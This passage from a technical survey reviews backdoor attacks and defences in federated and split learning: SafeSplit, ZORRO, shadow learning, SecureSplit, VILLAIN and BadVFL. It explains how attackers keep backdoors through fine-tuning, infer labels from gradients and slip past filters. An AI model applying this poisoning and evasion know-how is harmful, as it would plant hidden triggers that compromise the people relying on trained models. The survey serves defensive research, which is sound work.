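Pham and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data, all clean. The table shows attack success rates when the trigger is a small coloured square. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to guide another. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that tends to shrink the large weights in backdoor neurons. "Resilient" is one version of the two-task method.

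| Dataset | Backdoor | Before defence | Fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Resilient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 100% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | Resilient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-10 | Ordinary | 99.4% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet-10 | Resilient | 100% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 86.3% |

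The resilient backdoor was weaker on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Its success rate fell as low as 36% with other triggers and versions of the method. But fine-tuning to remove the ordinary backdoor from models trained on this dataset cut clean accuracy from 89.7% to 51.4%.

The learning rate also made a large difference. Fine-tuning at half the rate left the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor at 93.3% instead of 3.1%. This may help explain why fine-tuning worked much better here than in the traffic-sign tests by Liu and colleagues and the Neural Cleanse team.

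These results are strong evidence against relying on a short round of fine-tuning. They say less about a ring, where honest clients train for much longer. Fifty epochs on 5% of the data amount to 2.5 epochs on the full dataset, and nine honest clients out of ten exceed that in three passes if each trains for one epoch per turn. On the other hand, an attacker who gets the last turn needs a backdoor that survives only whatever fine-tuning the users do afterwards. The main experiments also didn't test pruning or trigger reconstruction, so a resilient backdoor might still be easy to find. (Backdoors in language models that persist through safety training raise the same problem.)

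One technique for preserving the backdoor was to penalise changes to important parameters, similar to what Song and colleagues proposed for honest clients. In a CIFAR-10 test without the search for flat regions, adding the penalty raised the backdoor's success rate after NAD from 42% to 80%. This supports the worry that reducing forgetting in a ring also protects backdoors, though here only the attacker applied the penalty.

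### When a filter lets a little through

A test that catches most attacks may still fail if training goes on long enough. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) calls this backdoor leakage. If a filter blocks 95% of poisoned updates and honest training never removes the effect of the rest, the backdoor takes about 20 times as long to develop.

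They trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 1,200 rounds with 15% of each round's clients malicious. The attack success rate ended above 98% against every existing defence they tested, including Multi-Krum, FLAME, clipping with noise and CRFL. With only 3% of clients malicious, the rates also approached 100% over 12,000 rounds. Dao and colleagues' attacks lasted 300 rounds, so their benchmark may overstate how well some filters work in longer training.

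Stopping training early can help. When 3% of clients were malicious, the model reached 99% clean accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. But when 25% were malicious, the model learned the backdoor before the main task.

Wang and colleagues combined filtering with early stopping in shadow learning, a method that trains two models. The main model learns from every client without any defence, so it adapts to new data but also acquires the backdoor. The shadow model starts from random parameters, learns only from clients that pass a filter, and stops training as soon as its accuracy levels off. The system uses the main model's prediction unless it is the attacker's target class, in which case it uses the shadow model's. In the road-sign example, the shadow model would classify every sign that the main model labels "speed limit".

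For the filter, each client averages the main model's internal representations of the client's target-class examples and sends the result to the server, which removes outliers. When the data for that class change, the server trains a new shadow model. If the defender doesn't know the target class, it can train a shadow model for each candidate and use those for which the filter separates the clients most clearly.

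With 15% of clients malicious, shadow learning kept the attack success rate to 0.7% on handwritten characters and 1.4% on CIFAR-10. With 45% malicious, the rates were 5.0% and 18.7%. When the handwriting data differed between clients and 15% were malicious, the rate was 3.1%, but it rose to 57% if clients sent a single average over all classes. Wang and colleagues also assumed that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol.

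That assumption would be a serious weakness in a ring. The filter could still compare several clients, because they could all calculate their representations from the same checkpoint before a pass around the ring begins. The clients it accepts could then train the shadow model in turn. But a dishonest client could send normal-looking representations for the check and then poison the model during its turn. Averaging would not dilute even a single attacker's change, because the attacker would train the whole shadow model alone during that turn.

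Early stopping may suit a ring better. In Nuding's traffic-sign experiment, the model took about 25 more passes to learn the backdoor than the main task when the attacker trained first. A shadow model stopped in that period might be useful for checking another model's predictions, though it would be too inaccurate to use alone.

In a ring, the effect of missed attacks depends on how quickly the model forgets them. Suppose a test misses one attack in 20, so an attacker gets through about five times in 100 passes. If nine honest turns leave 39% of the attacker's change, as in the simple model, only 6% remains after three passes, and a missed attack matters mainly near the end of training. If honest turns remove almost nothing, a single missed attack may be enough to leave a backdoor in the final model.

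### Resetting layers

*Fed-CBE* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defends against attackers who build a backdoor gradually over many rounds of federated learning. It runs on the clients and has three parts. Each client periodically resets some of the network's deep layers, alternating between them, to destroy what the attacker has built up. It also trains the network to divide the probability not assigned to the correct class evenly among the wrong ones. Given a photograph of a stop sign, for example, the network should assign "speed limit" and "warning" the same probability. Finally, the client restores accuracy through knowledge distillation, in which the repaired model learns to imitate the client's own earlier models.

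Li and colleagues report attack success rates near zero in most settings across three datasets, with no loss of clean accuracy. The rates stayed very low even when a large share of the clients were malicious.

A client in a ring has the complete model, its own data and copies of the models it trained in earlier passes, which is all this method needs. But a reset affects the only current copy of the model, including what other clients have taught it. The client's earlier models can restore only what they had learned, so the model might lose the ability to recognise a rare disease that another hospital has just taught it. Those earlier models may also contain the backdoor, because the client trained them from models that the attacker had already changed. Training the reset model to imitate them on clean photographs might not bring the backdoor back, but that would need testing. In U-shaped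 split learning, a client could reset only the head and tail, so the server would have to reset the backbone.

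## Inspecting checkpoints and rolling back in sequential split learning

SafeSplit and ZORRO defend U-shaped split learning against dishonest clients by storing several recent checkpoints and scoring them after every turn. If the newest checkpoint scores badly, the next client continues from an older one. SafeSplit has the server check the backbone, while ZORRO has each client check the head and tail and prove that it did so correctly.

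Rieger and colleagues designed SafeSplit for groups in which fewer than half of the clients are dishonest. With $N$ clients, the server stores the backbones from the last $N$ turns. After each turn it goes through three steps:

1. It gives every stored backbone two scores, a frequency score and a "rotational distance".
2. For each score, it accepts the $N/2+1$ backbones with the lowest values.
3. It finds the newest backbone that both scores accept, and the next client continues from there.

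The next client also needs the head and tail from the same turn as the backbone. The server never sees these parts, so each client signs its own and passes them on together with those of earlier clients. SafeSplit doesn't ban a client whose backbone it rejects, so an honest client that fails the test loses one turn and can try again in the next pass.

### The frequency score

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of wave patterns. For a table $S$ with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, the amount of each pattern is

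$$X(k,l) = a_k a_l \sum_{m=0}^{p-1}\sum_{n=0}^{q-1} S(m,n)\cos\frac{k\pi(2m+1)}{2p}\cos\frac{l\pi(2n+1)}{2q}$$

Higher values of $k$ and $l$ stand for patterns that change faster across the table. With the usual scaling constants $a_k$ and $a_l$, the row (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0) because it is flat. The row (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (0, 0.77, 0, 1.85), with most of its length in the highest frequency.

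The server transforms the change in the backbone $B_t$ during turn $t$ and keeps only the low frequencies. It then adds up the distances to the set $\mathcal{N}_t$ of the $N/2+1$ nearest results from the stored turns:

$$S_t = \mathrm{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1}), \qquad E_t = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_t}\|S_t - S_i\|$$

Apart from the transform, this score is nearly the same as Krum's, and it ignores distant updates for the same reason. With ten clients, each score is the sum of six distances. If four attackers send identical updates, each of their scores still includes the distances to at least two honest updates.

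The formula assumes that the client started from $B_{t-1}$. After a rollback, the client starts from an older backbone, so the server should subtract that backbone instead. Otherwise the next honest client's update would seem to contain the negative of the attacker's change.

Rieger and colleagues justify SafeSplit's focus on low frequencies by citing research in which low frequencies changed most in early training, when a network learns new behaviour. They expect a backdoor to need large low-frequency changes as well, because it contradicts what the network has learned from honest clients. But that research was about the frequencies of the function a network computes, meaning how quickly its output varies with its input, whereas SafeSplit uses the frequencies of the weights. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and reordering them would scramble the frequencies of the weights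 without changing what the network does.

The score may still work, because the order stays the same from turn to turn, so the low frequencies summarise each update consistently. Experiments would have to show whether they separate attackers from honest clients better than another summary would. The adapted Krum that failed where SafeSplit succeeded used ordinary distances, but it also lacked the second score and the preference for recent backbones.

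### Does the rotational distance measure rotation?

Rieger and colleagues intend the second score to capture changes in the backbone's direction and to ignore changes in its scale. In the conference paper, Rieger and colleagues start from the angle between successive backbones:

$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{B_t\cdot B_{t-1}}{\|B_t\|\,\|B_{t-1}\|}$$

This is a real angle, and multiplying a backbone by two does not affect it. In the later full version, however, a footnote calls the arccosine an accident, and the formula is an arctangent that the server takes of each parameter separately. The server subtracts successive values, divides by a full circle and compares the result with those of the other turns:

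$$\theta_t = \arctan(B_t), \qquad RD_t = \frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}}{2\pi}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j |RD_i - RD_j|$$

The problem appears even in a backbone with two parameters. If it goes from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2), its direction stays the same, but both arctangents rise by about 0.10. If it goes from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), it turns by 90 degrees, and the arctangents change by about −0.10 and 0.10. The size of the changes is about the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the backbone's direction changed.

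The arctangent of a small number is almost equal to the number itself, and most weights in a network are small. The formula is therefore close to an ordinary distance between updates, divided by $2\pi$, and it does depend on scale.

An appendix to the full version gives another construction, which also appears in the conference slides by Rieger and colleagues. The server arranges the weights in a table and multiplies each weight $w$ by the mean of its row, $r$, and by the mean of its column, $c$. It treats the two products as coordinates and takes the angle of that point. But if the coordinates are $wr$ and $wc$, their ratio is $c/r$, so apart from its effect on the means, $w$ affects the angle only through its sign. A large change that keeps a weight's sign then matters only through the two means, while a tiny weight that switches from positive to negative turns its angle by 180 degrees.

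Neither of the later formulas measures how far the backbone has turned. The score could still help detect attackers, and the experiments suggest that the two scores work well together. But anyone who wants to rebuild SafeSplit has to choose among three formulas that can rank the same backbones differently.

### Accepting six backbones out of ten

With ten clients, the server accepts six of the ten stored backbones under each score. The two accepted sets share at least $6+6-10=2$ backbones, so the server always has one to resume from. The same holds for any even number of clients $N$, because $2(N/2+1)-N=2$.

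The overlap doesn't guarantee that the shared backbones are honest, so the defence relies on the scores to distinguish honest backbones from poisoned ones. Suppose four clients are dishonest. If the frequency score excludes four honest backbones and the rotational distance excludes the other two honest ones and two poisoned ones, only poisoned backbones remain.

Each score also excludes four of the ten backbones when nobody attacks. With random rankings, the newest backbone would pass both tests 60% of the time if the scores always agreed and 36% of the time if they were independent. Rieger and colleagues themselves require that a defence be able to accept every model when there is no attack, but this rule can't accept all ten at once.

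The measured loss of accuracy is much smaller than random rankings would suggest. After 50 passes without an attack, clean accuracy was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it. This is probably because only the newest backbone has to pass the check for training to continue normally, and updates tend to shrink as the model learns, so the outlier is often an old backbone. As with robust aggregation, though, the loss may fall mostly on honest clients with unusual data, and accuracy on cases that only they have could drop by much more than the average of 2.7 points.

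SafeSplit also depends on the order of turns. In a fixed ring, the last ten turns belong to ten different clients, so if most clients are honest, most stored backbones come from honest clients. If the coordinator instead draws a new order for every pass, a client may train late in one pass and early in the next, and three attackers could take six of the last ten turns. Random order makes it harder for an attacker to get the last turn, but it weakens SafeSplit's assumption that most stored backbones come from honest clients.

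### SafeSplit's results

Rieger and colleagues used ten clients in most tests, two of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, each client drew 80% of its images from all classes and the rest from one main class. The pixel trigger was a coloured or white rectangle, and the semantic trigger was a striped background behind a car. The attackers wanted the model to classify cars with this background as birds.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: SafeSplit | Clean accuracy: no defence | Clean accuracy: SafeSplit |
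|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| Handwritten digits, pixel | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Clothing, pixel | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, pixel | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Traffic signs, pixel | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

Clean accuracy fell most with the semantic trigger. The table understates this drop because it compares the defended model with an undefended model that the attack had already harmed. Honest training without a defence reached 69.3%, so the attack and the defence together lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points.

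The differences between the lowest success rates mean little. When Rieger and colleagues put the red rectangle on test images, an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model classified 10.5% of them as birds. This is far above the 0.3% in the table, so the background rate must vary a good deal between models.

Attackers who knew how SafeSplit works did no better. In several tests they also knew the backbone's parameters, which a real client would not. They tried to lower one or both scores and to stay close to an honest model, but the attack success rate was 0% each time. The rate also stayed at 0% when the attackers poisoned from 25% to 100% of their data.

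*SecureSplit*, which proposes a competing defence, reports weaker results for SafeSplit with the same number of clients and attackers and the same kind of attack. With SafeSplit in place, the attack still succeeded 32% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 23% of the time on handwritten digits, where Rieger and colleagues had measured zero. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, SafeSplit reduced the success rate from 72% to 15%. SafeSplit helped in these tests but did not stop the backdoor. The confusion over the rotational distance may partly explain the weaker results, since a team working from the conference paper would find the arccosine formula.

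### Clients who check their own models

SafeSplit inspects only the backbone, which in the ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10 has about 11.2 million parameters, compared with fewer than 15,000 in the head and tail. But a dishonest client can replace the head and tail with anything before handing them over. Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor needs changes to the backbone as well, and their attempt to train one into the tail alone failed even without a defence. This was one experiment with one way of training the tail, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor in the tail alone.

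Sheybani and colleagues, four of whom also worked on SafeSplit, designed ZORRO to check the head and tail, which SafeSplit leaves out. After training, each client arranges its changes to these parameters in a square table and applies the discrete cosine transform. It then adds up the absolute values of the low-frequency coefficients, which are about an eighth of the total number. ZORRO treats a higher sum as a higher risk of poisoning.

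This score measures the size of an update, whereas SafeSplit's frequency score measures how far an update is from the others, so ZORRO doesn't need an honest majority. Norm clipping uses a similar measurement but shrinks large updates, while a ZORRO client removes the models that contain them.

Each client receives a queue of $k=3$ checkpoints and a pointer to the one it should start from. After training, it has four models. It removes the model with the highest score, moves the pointer to the model with the lowest, and passes on the remaining three. Before comparing the scores, it divides the oldest model's score by 0.7 and multiplies the new model's score by 0.7. This makes the oldest model more likely to leave the queue and the new one more likely to become the next starting point.

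Suppose the stored models score 10, 11 and 12, from oldest to newest. The table shows the adjusted scores for a new model that scores 12, as one from an honest client might, and for one that scores 30.

| Score of new model | Oldest (10) | Middle (11) | Latest stored (12) | New | Removed | Next client starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.3 | 11 | 12 | 8.4 | Oldest | New |
| 30 | 14.3 | 11 | 12 | 21 | New | Middle |

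If the new model scores 12, training moves forward with it. If it scores 30, it leaves the queue immediately and the pointer moves to the middle model. The group therefore also loses the turn that produced the latest stored model, although nothing was wrong with that model.

A new model that scores less than about 15.7 (11 divided by 0.7) would become the next starting point. One that scores 18 would stay in the queue but not become the starting point. It would lose its discount in the next turn, and if the next client's model scored 12, that client would remove the model that scored 18.

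*ZORRO* gives two slightly different versions of this rule. The table follows the detection algorithm, which uses the adjusted scores for both decisions. The proof algorithm adjusts the oldest score only when choosing which model to remove, and the new score only when choosing the next starting point. Under the proof algorithm, if the new model scores 30, the oldest model's 10 is the lowest score when the starting point is chosen, so the group goes back one turn further. A working system has to use the same version for detection and proof, because an honest client that followed the detection algorithm in this case would point to the middle model and fail the proof.

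The factor of 0.7 is a compromise that Sheybani and colleagues found by testing:

| Factor | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Newest honest model ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.9% | 73.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 3.2% | 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 23.6% | 89.7% |

Without any adjustment, the pointer stays on old models with small updates and training hardly advances, but too strong an adjustment lets poisoned models through. When the queue held only one model, the attack success rate was 35.4%, while a queue of 40 reduced clean accuracy to 59.0%.

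The rule as written prefers small updates, so a client could stop training by returning the head and tail unchanged. Its model would score zero, which would always be the lowest score, and every later client would start from it. Sheybani and colleagues assume that attackers want to keep the model useful, so their threat model excludes this kind of sabotage. But an honest client with very little data might cause a milder form of the same problem.

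### Proving that the check took place

A dishonest client has no reason to remove its own model from the queue, so ZORRO requires clients to prove that they followed the rule. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Both the next client and the server must check the proof, because if only the next client did, two dishonest clients in a row could agree to accept a false one.

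The server keeps a hash of every model in the queue. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and it reveals practically nothing about the parameters. The client proves three things:

- The models it scored match the hashes.
- It computed the transforms and scores correctly.
- It removed the model with the highest score and pointed to the one with the lowest.

If the proof fails, the group knows which client is responsible and can exclude it.

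Computing the cosine transform inside such a proof would be very slow. Sheybani and colleagues use a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm, which checks the result of a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If $U$ is the square table of changes and $C$ is the fixed matrix of cosines, the transform is $D = CUC^T$. The client first commits to $D$ by giving its hash. The verifier then picks a random vector $r$, and the client proves that

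$$Dr = C\big(U(C^T r)\big)$$

For a million parameters, the table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the full transform directly takes about two billion multiplications, while computing both sides of this equation takes about four million in total. Sheybani and colleagues measured a speed-up of around a hundredfold.

The check is reliable because the client doesn't know $r$ when it commits to $D$. Suppose the true $D$ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 9), and the client claims (2, 0) and (0, 1) to lower its score. If $r$ is (1, 1), the true product is (2, 9) and the false one is (2, 1), so the verifier detects the false claim. If $r$ is (1, 0), both products are (2, 0) and the verifier misses it. A check with a random vector of zeros and ones misses a false result at most half the time, so the chance of missing it in 20 independent checks is below one in a million.

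The proofs added less than ten seconds per turn for client-side parts with a million parameters, so 1,000 turns would add less than three hours in total. Searching for a trigger after every turn would add much more. However, Sheybani and colleagues timed the proofs on a server with up to 100 threads, and a phone would probably need longer. Clients exchanged less than 200 megabytes per proof, even with ten million parameters.

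### A correct calculation is not a harmless model

A valid proof shows that the client applied the scoring rule correctly to the right models, but the client may still have trained on poisoned data, and a model with a low score may still contain a backdoor. With the factor set to 0.5, the attack succeeded about a third of the time, even though every client in that experiment could have produced a valid proof.

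Sheybani and colleagues argue that the queue always contains at least one honest model if it contains one at the start. Each turn, the client adds one model and removes the one with the highest score, so the honest model remains if the new model is poisoned and scores highest. If a poisoned model scores lower, the client removes another model, which may be the honest one. Cryptography prevents the client from lying about its score, but only experiments can show how well the score detects backdoors.

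In the experiments, clients did not always remove poisoned models when they could. On CIFAR-10, when the queue contained a poisoned model, the model they removed was poisoned 86% of the time. On photographs of clothing, the figure was 59%. The final models were nevertheless almost as good as honestly trained ones:

| Dataset | Attack success: honest training | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: ZORRO | Clean accuracy: honest training | Clean accuracy: ZORRO |
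|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 93.3% | 4.5% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.2% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Clothing | 1.2% | 100.0% | 1.4% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| Forest cover (tabular) | 0.0% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 66.4% | 66.9% |

Sheybani and colleagues summarise the success rate as less than 6%, which leaves out the 37.0% on handwritten digits, but they have a good explanation for this exception. The rate was high in only one of three runs, and in all three the clients had removed every poisoned model. In a follow-up test, each of three unpoisoned models assigned a single arbitrary digit to every image with a white rectangle in the corner, probably because no training image has anything there. If that digit is the attacker's target, the success rate is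 100% even without a backdoor. With ten digits and three runs, the chance of at least one such match is 27%. The same effect might account for some of the 23% success rate that remained with SafeSplit on handwritten digits in the outside test.

ZORRO also did well against informed attackers. Those who disguised their changes with noise had the highest success rate, 6.2%. ZORRO cut the success rate of edge-case attacks from 95% to 1.3%.

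In these tests, six versions of the attack, with different amounts of poisoned data and different training settings, ended with exactly the same success rate (3.16%) and clean accuracy (73.51%). Such an exact match would be unlikely if the attacks had affected the final model. More likely, no client in those runs ever started from a poisoned checkpoint, even though some poisoned models stayed in the queue for a while.

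Most of these experiments began with three passes of honest training, which favours the defence because a backdoor then has to contradict behaviour the model has already learned. For groups that can't arrange this, Sheybani and colleagues propose starting with what amounts to one round of parallel training. Every client trains separately from the same random model, and the last client then uses ZORRO to choose the best result. In their tests this always selected an honest client's model, even when the dishonest clients came first in the order.

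### Which assumptions does each defence need?

| | SafeSplit | ZORRO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The server | Each client, while the server and the next client verify the proof |
| Part it inspects | Backbone | Head and tail |
| Dishonest clients | At most $N/2-1$ | Any number, if the queue starts with an honest model and the score detects poisoned ones |
| Stored models | The last $N$ | Three |
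| What later clients see | Heads and tails from up to $N$ turns | Heads, tails and updates from three turns |
| What the server sees | Backbones | Backbones, hashes and proofs |
| Server | Honest, not working with attackers | Honest, not working with attackers |

ZORRO can tolerate more dishonest clients than SafeSplit, but this advantage is conditional. SafeSplit fails if attackers form the majority and send similar updates, because an honest update then becomes the outlier. ZORRO scores each update using only that update, so a majority can't change the score in this way. But with more attackers, there are also more turns in which to produce a poisoned model with a low score.

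As with clipping, small changes could add up over many passes. Sheybani and colleagues argue that later honest turns will overwrite any manipulation small enough to pass inspection, but this may not hold for changes that affect only triggered inputs. Their informed attackers failed to build up a backdoor this way, but a longer run would be a harder test.

Both defences depend on an honest server. A server working with an attacker could skip SafeSplit's check or accept a false proof in ZORRO. It could also combine its backbone with a client's head and tail to get the complete network, which neither the server nor the client should have. Research on dishonest servers treats this as a separate problem.

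The two defences inspect different parts of the network, so a group could use both and continue only from a checkpoint that passes both tests. Sheybani and colleagues suggest this combination but did not test it. It would reduce accuracy somewhat, because the tests would reject different honest turns. Simply merging the rules would be unwise. When Sheybani and colleagues applied a version of SafeSplit's frequency score to ZORRO's short queue, it skipped the newest honest model 86% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 61.5%.

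Neither method requires a split network. In cyclic weight transfer, a server that relays the model could run SafeSplit on all the parameters, leaving no head or tail uninspected. The clients could also use ZORRO's check on the complete model, with larger proofs. The proofs would be less useful without a server because they are interactive, so only the parties who take part in them can rely on the result. If the next client is dishonest, an honest client elsewhere in the ring has no evidence that the check took place. Several clients would therefore have to verify every proof and keep the hashes themselves.

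## Backdoors carried by activations and gradients across the cut

SafeSplit and ZORRO inspect the parameters that a dishonest client has changed. But in split learning, parties also change each other's layers through what they send across the cut. A client's activations serve as training data for the server's layers, and the server's gradients determine how the client's layers change. A dishonest party can therefore try to plant a backdoor in a part of the network that it never holds.

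Planting a backdoor is fairly easy for a client in U-shaped training, because the client has both the data and the labels. Khan and Michalas (2025) point out in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that it is harder for a client when the server keeps the labels. A dishonest server never sees the data, though it may have the labels.

### Finding out the labels

Suppose the bank and online shop from the earlier example use vertical split learning to predict which of their shared customers will repay a loan. Only the server knows who repaid earlier loans. The shop is dishonest and wants the model to approve any customer the shop chooses.

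Unlike the attacker in the road-sign example, the shop can't change labels. It can only add a trigger to the records of customers who repaid, so that the server's layers learn to associate the trigger with repayment. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, and it requires the shop to find out who repaid.

The gradients that the server returns reveal this. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the model's final scores is $p-y$, where $p$ is the model's class probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. If the model gives a customer a 90% chance of repaying and the customer does repay, the gradient is (−0.1, 0.1). If the customer does not repay, it is (0.9, −0.9), which is nine times as long. The shop receives this gradient only after it has passed back through the server's layers, but its size still indicates whether the activations fit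 the label.

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds an attack on this principle. The attacker starts with one example it knows is in the target class and uses the gradients to identify others. It then adds a randomly varied trigger to its activations for those examples, without changing the underlying data. The attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples, but the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average across four image and two financial datasets.

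Once the model is in use, the shop adds the trigger to the activations it sends for a new customer. So only the shop can use this backdoor, and only while it takes part in predictions. The customer's records don't have to contain anything unusual. A search for a small patch on the input, as in Neural Cleanse, wouldn't cover the activations, where this trigger is added, although the server could run a similar search over them.

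Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro put the trigger in the data instead. In *BadVFL* (2023), the attacker holds part of each image. It picks a source class and a target class, then alters its part of some target-class images until their activations resemble those of source-class images with the trigger. The server trains on the altered images with their true label, so it learns to give that label to activations of this kind. Later, a source-class image with the trigger produces similar activations and gets the target label. The attack is easier when the two classes already have similar activations. (Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, describe a different attack with the same name.)

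### Comparing examples instead of clients

The server can compare one customer's activations with another's, but it cannot usefully compare the shop's with the bank's, because they describe different things about a customer. Each client's activations in a batch come from the same layers with the same parameters, since the clients adjust their layers only after the gradients come back. They therefore differ only because of the data or tampering, whereas two honest updates in a ring may differ just because they started from different models. The server also has much more to compare, such as 5,000 examples in a batch instead of ten updates in a round.

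This kind of comparison requires most examples to be clean, whether or not most clients are honest. The shop could be one of only two clients and still have poisoned just 1% of the examples.

However, activations also differ between honest examples. In parallel training, honest updates are noisy estimates of roughly the same improvement, so a server can use the middle of the updates it receives as its best estimate. In split training, the activations for a stop sign and a speed-limit sign should be far apart, because the server's layers use that difference to classify them. A defence has to find the small shift caused by a trigger among these much larger differences.

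### SecureSplit

In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues try to make that small shift larger before looking for outliers. In each training round the server takes five steps:

1. It joins the clients' activations for each example end to end, which gives one vector per example.
2. It compresses each vector to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close together. The aim is to remove noise.
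3. It expands each pair back to the original number of dimensions with a polynomial kernel, which uses products of the numbers. This can enlarge differences. For example, 2 and 2.1 differ by 0.1, but their squares differ by 0.41.
4. It finds the coordinate-wise median of the expanded vectors and the smallest radius $R$ around it that contains at least half of them.
5. It enlarges this radius and trains only on the examples inside it.

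The enlarged radius is

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha+\sigma}\right)R$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the expanded vectors and $\alpha$ is 1.5 by default. Dou and colleagues expect poisoned activations to raise the variance, so the radius grows less when the variance is high.

Suppose ten one-dimensional vectors have the values −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2. The median is 0 and $R$ is 0.2. The variance is about 0.42, so the enlarged radius is about 0.30. The server keeps eight examples and removes the 2, which may be poisoned, and the −0.4, which probably isn't.

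The formula depends on the units. If every value were ten times larger, the variance would be a hundred times larger and the extra margin would almost disappear, even though no example would be more suspicious. The expansion also can't restore detail that the compression lost, although Dou and colleagues describe it that way. It is a function of two numbers, so it can change the distances but can't add information that those numbers lack.

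The transformation seems to account for most of the reduction in attack success. When Dou and colleagues applied the basic radius $R$ to the original activations on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 45 to 67% of the time, compared with at most 4% when they applied it to the expanded vectors. Enlarging the radius mainly improved clean accuracy, from about 80% to 85%.

### Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum on activations

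Dou and colleagues also applied trimmed mean and Multi-Krum to the activations, treating each example as these methods normally treat a client's update. In the main tests, four clients held different features of the same images. One client was malicious and poisoned 1% of the examples, starting two thirds of the way through training.

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The Fu and He attacks, which Dou and colleagues name after their first authors, replace the client's activations with a fixed trigger. The adaptive attacker knows how SecureSplit works and searches for the strongest trigger that stays inside the radius. VFLIP, an earlier defence, uses a separate network to find and repair abnormal activations.

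| Attack | No defence | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | VFLIP | SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% | 57% | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| Fu | 72% | 62% | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| BadVFL | 47% | 40% | 34% | 13% | 4% |
| He | 72% | 60% | 58% | 9% | 7% |
| Adaptive | 79% | 72% | 55% | 15% | 8% |
| *Average clean accuracy* | 82% | 77% | 70% | 75% | 85% |

On average, trimmed mean lowered the attack success rate by 11 points and clean accuracy by 5. Multi-Krum lowered the attack success rate by 17 points and clean accuracy by 13. Both rules did somewhat better in a few other tests. For instance, Multi-Krum cut BadVFL's success rate on handwritten digits from 70% to 33%. But on ImageNette, BadVFL succeeded slightly more often with trimmed mean than with no defence.

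A common model state makes comparison possible, but not every comparison is useful. The examples with the most extreme activations are probably often clean examples from distinctive classes, while poisoned examples may fall well inside the range. Trimmed mean also suits this task poorly. In parallel training, it averages the values left after trimming, but here the server needs a separate vector for each example. *SecureSplit* doesn't make clear what happens to an example when only some of its values are trimmed.

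The gap widened with more attackers. When three of eight clients were malicious, attacks succeeded 82 to 95% of the time against trimmed mean and 79 to 89% against Multi-Krum. Against SecureSplit, the four existing attacks succeeded 4 to 7% of the time and the adaptive attack succeeded 14% of the time.

SecureSplit uses one centre for all classes. In principle, if nine classes lie close together and the tenth lies far away, the filter could remove every honest example of the tenth class. The average accuracies show no sign of this, but per-class accuracy would be a better test.

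### Class prototypes

Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, avoid this problem by comparing each example with others that have the same label. Their defence also runs on the server:

1. For each class $c$, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the activations as the class's prototype $p_c$.
2. It describes each activation $E_k$ by its cosine similarity to every prototype, which gives a vector $v_k$ with one number per class.
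3. It takes the median $\mu_c$ of these vectors in each class and scores each example by its distance from the median for its own label, $s_k = \|v_k-\mu_{y_k}\|$.
4. It ranks the scores within each class and removes the examples with the highest ones.

Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) for stop signs and (0, 1) for speed-limit signs. An unpoisoned speed-limit sign with an activation of (0.1, 1) has a similarity of about 0.10 to the stop-sign prototype and 1.00 to the speed-limit prototype. If this activation is typical of its class, its score is close to zero. A poisoned activation of (0.8, 0.6) with the same label has similarities of 0.80 and 0.60, so its score is about 0.8.

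The ranking uses a method from conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. For an example in a class with the set of scores $S_c$, the server computes

$$p_k = \frac{|\{s\in S_c : s\ge s_k\}|+1}{|S_c|+1}$$

and keeps the example if $p_k$ is above a threshold $\alpha$. In a class of 99 examples, the one with the highest score has a $p_k$ of 0.02.

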